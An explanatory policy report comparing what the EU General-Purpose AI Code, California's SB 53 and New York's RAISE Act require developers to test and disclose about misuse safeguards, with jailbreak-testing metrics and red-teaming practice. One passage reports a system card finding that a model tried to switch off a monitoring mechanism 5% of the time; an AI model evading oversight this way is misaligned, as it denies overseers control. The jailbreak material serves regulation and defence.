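# What the EU General-Purpose AI Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose about misuse safeguards

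## What a misuse safeguard is and what there is to disclose about it

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes it harder or impossible to use an AI model to cause harm, for instance to write ransomware or prepare a biological attack. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models use several safeguards for each model they release. For years these companies decided what to tell outsiders about them. Three sets of rules written in 2025 and 2026 change that: the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require developers to document their safeguards and disclose some of that documentation to a regulator or the public. It is less clear whether the rules push developers towards a common metric, which every developer would define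 and test in the same way, or leave each company to report in its own way.

The EU code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that signs the code (a signatory) relies on it to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The obligations began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but models already on the market before the first date have until August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The two state laws set their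 threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Both place their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", whose group had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. Both address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable, material risk that one incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and is the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). The RAISE Act covers companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in New York and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk's 2026 summary of the final text.

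### The main kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working ransomware. In a 2026 post before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests about cyberattacks more reliably.

Filters are separate programs, usually smaller AI models, that check what users send to the main model and what it sends back. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described filters that sort requests into four groups. The filters are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware. They also block "high-risk dual use" work such as penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who has that permission. They let through much of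 the "low-risk dual use" group and are meant to let through benign work such as debugging.

Account monitoring covers a longer stretch than a single exchange. If the logs show one account asking week after week for different parts of a piece of malware, the developer can close the account. Milder responses exist too: according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. (A system card is a developer's own public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.)

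The last main kind of safeguard is limiting access to vetted users. *Behold Mythos!* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and sold Claude Fable 5, with extra precautions, to everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. A statement about "the model's safeguards" is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies which customers it applies to.

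*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the leading models, describes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop a person who has access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards deny that person access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear. These categories don't cover protection against theft of the model. The EU code uses "safety mitigation" and the state laws use "mitigation" for what this report calls a misuse safeguard.

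Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can disable the filters and cheaply undo the refusal training, and the developer can no longer fix weaknesses found later.

### How developers test safeguards

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. They may use their own staff, hire an outside firm, or pay a bounty to anyone who reports a working attack.

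A tester must choose whether to attack the bare model, a single filter, or the whole system as customers use it. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card on the model without its production filters, and noted that the tests therefore measure only one layer of protection. The choice can reverse a finding. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) describes testing several variants of a later OpenAI model before its release on 17 November 2026. One early variant, with the biological filters off, rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, while every variant with full production safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the filters. If OpenAI had tested only the complete system, it would have seen a perfect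 score and missed that the early variant depended almost entirely on the filters to block these requests.

Developers and outside testers express what they find in four main measures.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a given test that get past the safeguards. In the simplest test, the tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts. If 20 out of 1,000 get harmful help, the rate is 2%. OpenAI instead publishes the share of prompts that the model refused, for a fixed set on biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. Other AI models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, which guards against the model doing well only because it has learned the test. A rate on fixed prompts doesn't account for attackers who read the refusal and try something else.

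The rate also depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. OpenAI's older models did worse on these prompts partly because the attackers had written them to defeat older models, so two developers using different sets cannot usefully compare their rates. They also cannot usefully compare rates if one allows a single attempt and the other allows a hundred. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 63%. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers accounts for this by counting the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attempts.

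The label "attack success rate" can also mislead, because it is used both for attacks on users and for misuse by them. The same system card gives a rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file make the model act against its user.

Another measure is the time that expert red-teamers need to find a bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Testers bypassed the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. Time is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage is, because they also have limited time and skill. But the institute cautions that it doesn't show whether the answers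 obtained are accurate or whether a novice could use them. The time also depends on who the experts are, so the figure is of little use unless the developer describes them.

A third figure is the number of universal jailbreaks found, meaning single attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. Testers care about these more than about attacks that work on only one question. The count doesn't show how hard testers looked, and finding none in an afternoon is weaker evidence of a strong safeguard than finding one in six months. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including the one that took 7 hours to jailbreak, so a reporting form with only a yes-or-no box for "universal jailbreak found" would have had the same entry for all of them.

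People also disagree about what to count as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, an outside hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026). In its post on the model's safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and offered a draft for cybersecurity. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Even a careful score holds only for the date it was assigned. In one of the draft's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell when it became public in December 2021 would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak rates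 zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The fourth measure is the false refusal rate, the share of a set of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Anthropic deliberately gave the filters on Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than those on its earlier models, and accepted that they would stop some legitimate security work. The false refusal rate doesn't count harmful requests that get through, but it belongs beside the attack success rate because a filter that blocked every request would stop every attack and still be useless. For this reason, OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones in a single chart.

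These figures alone don't show whether a safeguard is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) outlines one possible way to decide, which developers would have to adapt to their own circumstances. The developer first chooses a metric and a risk threshold. It then estimates by red-teaming how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguard, testing the components separately if the whole is too unwieldy. It uses the estimate to model how many people would give up at that level of effort and how much harm the rest could do. If the resulting risk is below the threshold, the release can go ahead, and the developer keeps testing afterwards to check that the estimate still holds.

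### What a rule can require, and who sees it

Outsiders cannot infer how strong a model's safeguards are from its other qualities, so they have to test the system or be told. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The effort a company had put into its defences explained far more. Protection also varied within a single model and was often much weaker outside biology.

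Take a filter against requests for help with biological weapons. A rule can require any of four things about it:

1. a description of the safeguard: the developer states that the filter exists, which requests it should block and which users it covers;
2. a test of the safeguard: the developer has somebody try to defeat the filter, and states who tried and by what method;
3. the test result: the developer states what came of the attempt, say one universal jailbreak after seven hours;
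4. the result in a prescribed form: the developer states the hours to the first universal jailbreak for testers of a set level of skill, who work through a set list of requests with all filters switched on.

Developers will report a common metric only if a rule prescribes the form of disclosure. If a rule only requires testing, a developer can comply by having its own staff test the model for an afternoon. If it requires results, the developer can still choose which measure to report. The same model may refuse 99% of last year's prompts and have a universal jailbreak that can be found in ten minutes, and the developer could report only the refusal rate because it looks better.

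A serious argument against prescribing the form of disclosure is that tests go out of date. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. It also warns readers not to compare most scores across its own system cards, since the prompts, grading and underlying policies keep changing. A metric fixed in law could end up measuring last year's attacks. A middle course is to standardise the questions and leave the choice of measurements open. The UK AI Security Institute published a template of this sort alongside its principles. Developers use it to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and argue that all this is sufficient. The template is voluntary, and two developers could answer every question in it and still produce figures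 that can't be compared.

Disclosure rules differ in who receives the information as well as in how much they require. Developers can give a regulator details that would help attackers or competitors if published, such as which kinds of request a filter handles badly. Publication also reaches independent researchers, who could check a result, and customers choosing between models. Under the EU code, signatories send the full report to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, whereas the California and New York laws rely mainly on publication, with redactions.

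## 2023 to mid-2025: voluntary frameworks, a vetoed California bill and the drafts of the EU code

### Voluntary disclosure

Before the three sets of rules, developers published information about their misuse safeguards voluntarily, though some had promised governments that they would. In 2023 the Biden administration and the G7 each secured commitments calling for AI companies to publish transparency reports (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also emphasized publication and added that companies would give more detail to trusted parties such as their home governments. None of these commitments prescribed a test or a unit of measurement, so each company decided what its reports would contain.

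Companies also began to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed by May 2024. A framework sets thresholds, usually levels of dangerous capability, and commits the company to specific actions if a model crosses one. It is a general plan, so it can describe the safeguards a company intends to use but not how well they worked on a given model. If companies published such results at all, they did so in system cards. The results could be quite precise. For example, OpenAI's system card for o1 reported that in one test the model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time. But OpenAI was free to omit that result or report it in another form.

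The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on 100 indicators, is the best measure of how much companies disclosed in this period. The average developer met 37 indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) noted in comments to the California working group. Bommasani and colleagues report that the 14 developers in the 2024 index averaged 47% on the indicators about risks but only 31% on those about mitigations. The index records only whether a developer disclosed something, so a high score would not have shown that its safeguards worked.

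Outsiders had trouble checking safeguards themselves because many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research on their models. Researchers who found flaws risked losing their accounts or even facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish independent testing done in the public interest.

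### SB 1047 and its test records

California came close to replacing this voluntary system in 2024. The state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

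Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol. It would have had to describe in detail how the developer would implement its safeguards, and set out a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. California's attorney general could have asked for the full text.

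The bill was stricter about test records. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would then have had to record the specific tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years. But SB 1047 required the records only "as and when reasonably possible". The duty covered tests of what the model could do, and the testing procedure had to take safeguards into account only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore have kept complete records of testing the bare model for biological knowledge without measuring how well its filters worked.

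The bill did not require developers to publish these records either. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have been the most likely outside reader of the records, and could have seen unredacted material where the audit required it. The public would have received a redacted audit report. The attorney general would also have received an annual statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

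These provisions would not have given developers a common metric, since each developer could have kept replicable records of its own test. Under the bill, judges deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of similarly powerful models, but they would have had no shared unit for the comparison.

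Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Newsom agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. None of these objections concerned the test records or the published protocol.

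### The California working group

In the month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of how California should govern AI. Their working group published its final report on 17 June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. In it, the group took no position on any particular bill but argued strongly for mandatory transparency.

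On safeguards, Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose the risks of their models, the mitigations they use and how the two relate. They also wanted outsiders to see how a developer concludes that a model is safe enough. For tests before release, they wanted to know how much time and access external testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what the testers could disclose.

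The main historical example that Bommasani and colleagues use is the first health warning US tobacco companies had to print, in 1966. It was a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for it in place of a stronger warning, although their own research had confirmed the harm. The group concluded that disclosure is not enough by itself and that independent parties must be able to verify what companies claim. The case also suggests that a company can comply with a permissive disclosure rule while telling the public very little.

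The group favoured standardisation in general but proposed no specific metric for safeguards. It called for "clear standards developed by policymakers" and for industry-wide transparency standards, and suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardised risk evaluations. It cited California's building codes as a precedent, since they limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches without preventing people from building houses. The analogy is imperfect because jailbreak tests, unlike stair heights, go out of date. The group itself described the science of AI evaluation as immature.

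American constitutional law is another reason to standardise. The group noted that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is reasonable. A refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts seems to fit that description better than a company's opinion on whether its safeguards are adequate.

### What the AI Act requires and why it needed a code

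The EU had already made safeguard testing a legal duty, but it was not yet in force. Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include documented adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. Recital 114, part of the non-binding preamble that guides interpretation, adds that providers should keep assessing and mitigating risks throughout the model's life, and that the adversarial testing may be internal or independent.

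The article doesn't specify a testing protocol, although the word "standardised" suggests a common metric. Nor does it specify how many attacks a developer must try, whether the filters should be on, or how to report the outcome. The Act usually leaves such details to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. No such standard was ready for general-purpose models, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice that translates the obligations into concrete measures. The drafters described their code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

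The drafters were independent experts whom the AI Office had chosen as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, also helped write the California report. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

### From the first draft to the final code

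The first draft of the EU code, dated 14 November 2024, covered misuse safeguards and protection against model theft in one measure. It also required the safety report a developer gave the AI Office to match what the developer had used internally to decide whether to release the model. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might start requiring approval before staff could research risks. The drafters removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the release decision. This addressed a real concern, but it also allowed a company to write one document for its own decision and another for the regulator.

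The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, was much more detailed. It would have required developers to describe their mitigations in a Model Report (the report on a model's risks and safeguards for the AI Office), discuss the mitigations' limitations, and compare the model's risk with and without them. The comparison would have shown how much the safeguards reduced the risk.

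The draft attached key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of its measures, often with numerical targets. For example:

- the Model Report compares risk with and without mitigations for 100% of the identified systemic risks;
- 80% of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier are state of the art;
- somebody has reproduced 50% of the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risk tier.

These targets measure how thorough the reporting and testing are, not how strong the safeguards are. A developer could have met the first target with either a number or a paragraph for each risk. The reproduction target would have been more useful to outsiders, because a result that someone else has reproduced is harder to dismiss as a product of the developer's own setup.

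Other provisions of the second draft came closer to a shared format. Where possible, developers were to define their risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They were also to use any reporting templates the AI Office provided, and otherwise to help develop templates that would make it "as easy as possible to compare results from different providers" and allow automated analysis. The drafters had not written such a template for safeguard tests, so how comparable the results became would have depended on later work.

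The drafters let developers choose their safeguards. They listed six kinds to consider, including input and output filters, refusal training and access only for vetted users, but argued that a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive. They also required outside assessment of a given risk before release only if the developer lacked the expertise or information to assess that risk itself, or could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. Companies had feared that a broader requirement would become a system of approval before release, while other stakeholders wanted external testing to be mandatory.

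The draft committed signatories to publishing at least their frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, such as system cards. They could redact details that would weaken a safeguard, or commercial information if its sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society of publishing it. The KPIs set the deadline for publication at five days after release on the EU market. These terms were already a concession to companies, which had objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

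The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March, contained no key performance indicators, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. One of their drafting principles was that measures should resist circumvention, for example by avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". This worry is reasonable for safeguards, since a developer can raise its refusal rate by training on prompts that resemble the test. The draft kept a broader duty for signatories to consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of any mitigations they put in place as part of their risk analysis. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, criticised the drafters in its commentary on the draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), for "diminishing transparency requirements overall", which it thought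 would hurt smaller developers and other small stakeholders.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each measure in the draft's safety and security section with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For the majority of measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the objection that the code demanded practices unfamiliar to the industry. It is much weaker evidence about safeguard testing. The comparison covered the commitment to consider how effective and robust mitigations are, but the majority finding is for the whole section, and a relevant passage can be a promise to red-team a filter rather than a result from doing so. Stelling and colleagues also did not present their comparison as an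 assessment of legal compliance.

The final code of 10 July 2025 dropped the KPIs, including the numerical targets for state-of-the-art and reproduced evaluations. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) keeps the general principle that signatories should continuously assess whether their mitigations work. The publication requirements are also weaker. The second draft would have had signatories publish a redacted Model Report or a similar document for every model with systemic risk, whereas the final code requires at most a summary.

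## July 2025: what the EU code requires developers to test, report and publish

### Legal status

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, and the code sets out one way to comply with it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", which is a stronger assurance than the code gives.

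Signatories get simpler supervision, which will focus on whether they adhere to the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Developers that don't sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is therefore a reference point even for companies that reject it. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by the European think tank interface, calls it "more or less a manual for compliance" that shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act.

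Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and if it changes the text, it will invite signatories to sign the new version.

The chairs and vice-chairs assumed that the Safety and Security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text.

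### How safeguards enter the release decision

Before a signatory places a model on the EU market, it must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Misuse safeguards matter for all of these except loss of control, where the main danger is the model's own behaviour.

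Each signatory sets its own limits of acceptable risk. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It records the tiers in a Safety and Security Framework, the code's version of the frameworks that companies had been publishing voluntarily, and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of giving it final approval.

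CSET points out that this lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but sees some protection in making them write the limits down beforehand, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a release. That protection is limited, because a signatory may confirm its Framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on the market and may revise it later, as long as it logs what changed and why. The AI Office would see if a company loosened its limits, but the code does not expressly forbid doing so.

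Measure 4.1 also requires the signatory to build a safety margin into its decision. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the signatory's safeguards, including the possibility that people will circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. A company that considers its model acceptable only because a filter blocks requests about biological weapons must therefore allow for the filter failing. The code does not specify how large the margin must be or what unit to express it in. It requires capability tiers to be measurable but does not require the same of safeguard strength.

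### What signatories must test

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove its refusals). It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Developers must take into account how they release the model, for instance whether they publish its weights. The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard, including input and output filters, refusal training and limiting access to vetted users, but only as examples.

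The main rule on testing safeguards is Appendix 3.3. It requires developers to test how well their safeguards work, including under attack, and to take three things into account:

- how far the safeguards work as planned, for example whether a biology filter blocks the requests it is supposed to block;
- how far people can get around them or switch them off, or have already done so, which brings in jailbreaks that outsiders have found;
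- how likely it is that the safeguards will become more or less effective in future, for example because attackers invent new methods.

The more a release decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. A developer can test a biology filter lightly if the model knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon, but must test it much harder if the model could help and the filter is the main reason for calling the risk acceptable. This is a sensible way to direct effort, and it closes a gap left by California's vetoed SB 1047.

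A safeguard can look strong because the testers were weak attackers. Appendix 3.2 addresses this by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant risk scenario. Testers can give the model more computing time or extra tools, fine-tune it, or write better prompts. The requirement is mainly about measuring what the model can do, but it applies to the same evaluations that must cover the safeguards, so a signatory would have trouble justifying weaker attackers for its jailbreak tests.

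However, signatories write their own risk scenarios. One company might plan for a lone amateur and another for a team of trained biologists, and both could truthfully report that their filters had worked.

All these evaluations must also be scientifically rigorous, which the code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is accurate for the test setting, and externally valid if it is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. It is reproducible if other people obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate each quality, and developers can choose among them. To show internal validity, a developer might use large samples, keep test questions out of the training data, or rerun a test with safeguards of varying strength. To show reproducibility, it might have a third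 party repeat the test or securely give the AI Office its data and code. A reproducible test can still measure something different from other developers' tests.

Appendix 3.4 of the code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Evaluation teams need expertise in both AI and the risk being tested, along with enough computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, they must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They can then compare it with the version on the market to separate what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent.

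Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators before release. The glossary defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. Signatories are exempt if the model is no riskier than an existing safe one, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. In the second case, the signatory must count the lack of an outside evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

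Outside evaluators work under the same appendix as the internal team, including its rule on testing safeguards. But no provision requires the outsiders themselves to attack the safeguards. A signatory might ask them to measure the model's knowledge of biology and leave the jailbreak tests to its own staff. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the AI Office.

CSET judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". Stelling and colleagues had found that several companies' documents already touched on most of the third draft's safety and security measures. But a company can endorse a practice in writing without following it thoroughly. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

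### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

Several of these duties require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. A developer therefore cannot meet these requirements just by copying what its competitors have agreed on.

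The code also defines "appropriate", a word it uses throughout. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something newer. According to a recital, signatories will often need at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

These definitions let the standard rise without anyone amending the code, whereas a numerical target set in July 2025 would have stayed the same as attackers improved. Suppose most companies test their safeguards with a fixed list of prompts, and researchers then publish an automated attacker that adapts to each refusal and succeeds far more often. A signatory that kept using only the list would struggle to call its methods state of the art.

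The same definitions may discourage the use of a common metric. If every developer ran the same jailbreak test identically, that test would almost by definition count as best practice, and the code calls for more than best practice. A signatory could run a shared test alongside newer ones, but no provision requires it to run the shared test.

It is also unclear who decides where the forefront lies. The signatory makes the first judgement, but it must be able to justify its choice of a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method to the AI Office on request. "Accepted amongst providers" is a weak test when there are only 5 to 15 providers, because a few large companies could in effect decide what best practice is. Under the recitals, a more efficient method should also count as advancing the state of the art if a company can show that it is at least as safe. This rewards useful inventions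 and gives companies another reason to develop their own tests.

### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report is where the test results go. On misuse safeguards, Measure 7.3 requires it to contain:

- a description of every safeguard, how it meets the robustness requirement in Measure 5.1, and its limitations;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test;
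- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the "fully elicited" model, whose abilities testers have drawn out as far as they can;
- a description of the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had.

The requirement to report all relevant results matters most because it limits a company's ability to report only the favourable ones. If a model had a high refusal rate but also an easily found universal jailbreak, the company would have to report both. The word "relevant" leaves some room for judgement, but a company could hardly argue that a working jailbreak for biological weapons was irrelevant.

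Developers must also explain how scores differ between versions of the model and between test settings, and compare them with human performance where that makes sense. This should show the AI Office how much a company's safeguards achieve, but the code does not require companies to compare their results with other developers'.

The random samples let the AI Office check whether the developer scored its tests fairly, without the developer choosing the examples. But if 2% of attacks in a test succeed, five random samples have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including a success. The AI Office would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number", and will usually need to for safeguard tests. The developer must also supply any exchange that materially affects the understanding of a risk, which should cover a serious jailbreak.

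Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe, in the same report, each version of the model and how the safeguards differ between versions. The developer also lists the topics on which the model should refuse instructions and provides the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a company that relies heavily on a filter might name the discovery of a reliable way around it. Naming these conditions is one of the code's more useful requirements, because the company has to say in advance what would lead it to reconsider whether the risks are acceptable.

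Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If the company used none, it must explain which exception applied. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could affect how regulators approach risk more generally, including information about whether safeguards work. The code's example is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

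Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for release no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or near miss, or when better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong. The measure doesn't list new jailbreaks as a separate ground, so whether one requires an update depends on how much the company's justification relied on the safeguard it defeats. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is no riskier than an existing safe model.

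The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for release and the information on wider changes in risk, but it can omit the list of safeguards and the test results, so a model could be on sale in the EU for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees either.

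Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep more detailed records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. These include descriptions of the safeguards and of the evaluations and their results. The AI Office can request these records.

If a safeguard fails and someone is seriously harmed, the signatory must send an initial report within two to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the kind of harm. It must also provide an analysis of the causes, including "any failures or circumventions" of its safeguards, but can do so after the initial report. The complete report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. A jailbreak that harms nobody is not a serious incident, so the AI Office would hear about it only through the Model Report or as part of a pattern of near misses connected to a serious incident.

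The AI Office will receive a great deal of material under the code, which is useful only if its staff can assess it. In the statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs and vice-chairs called their own chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" but warned that it would not be enough alone. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to publish continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes.

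### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

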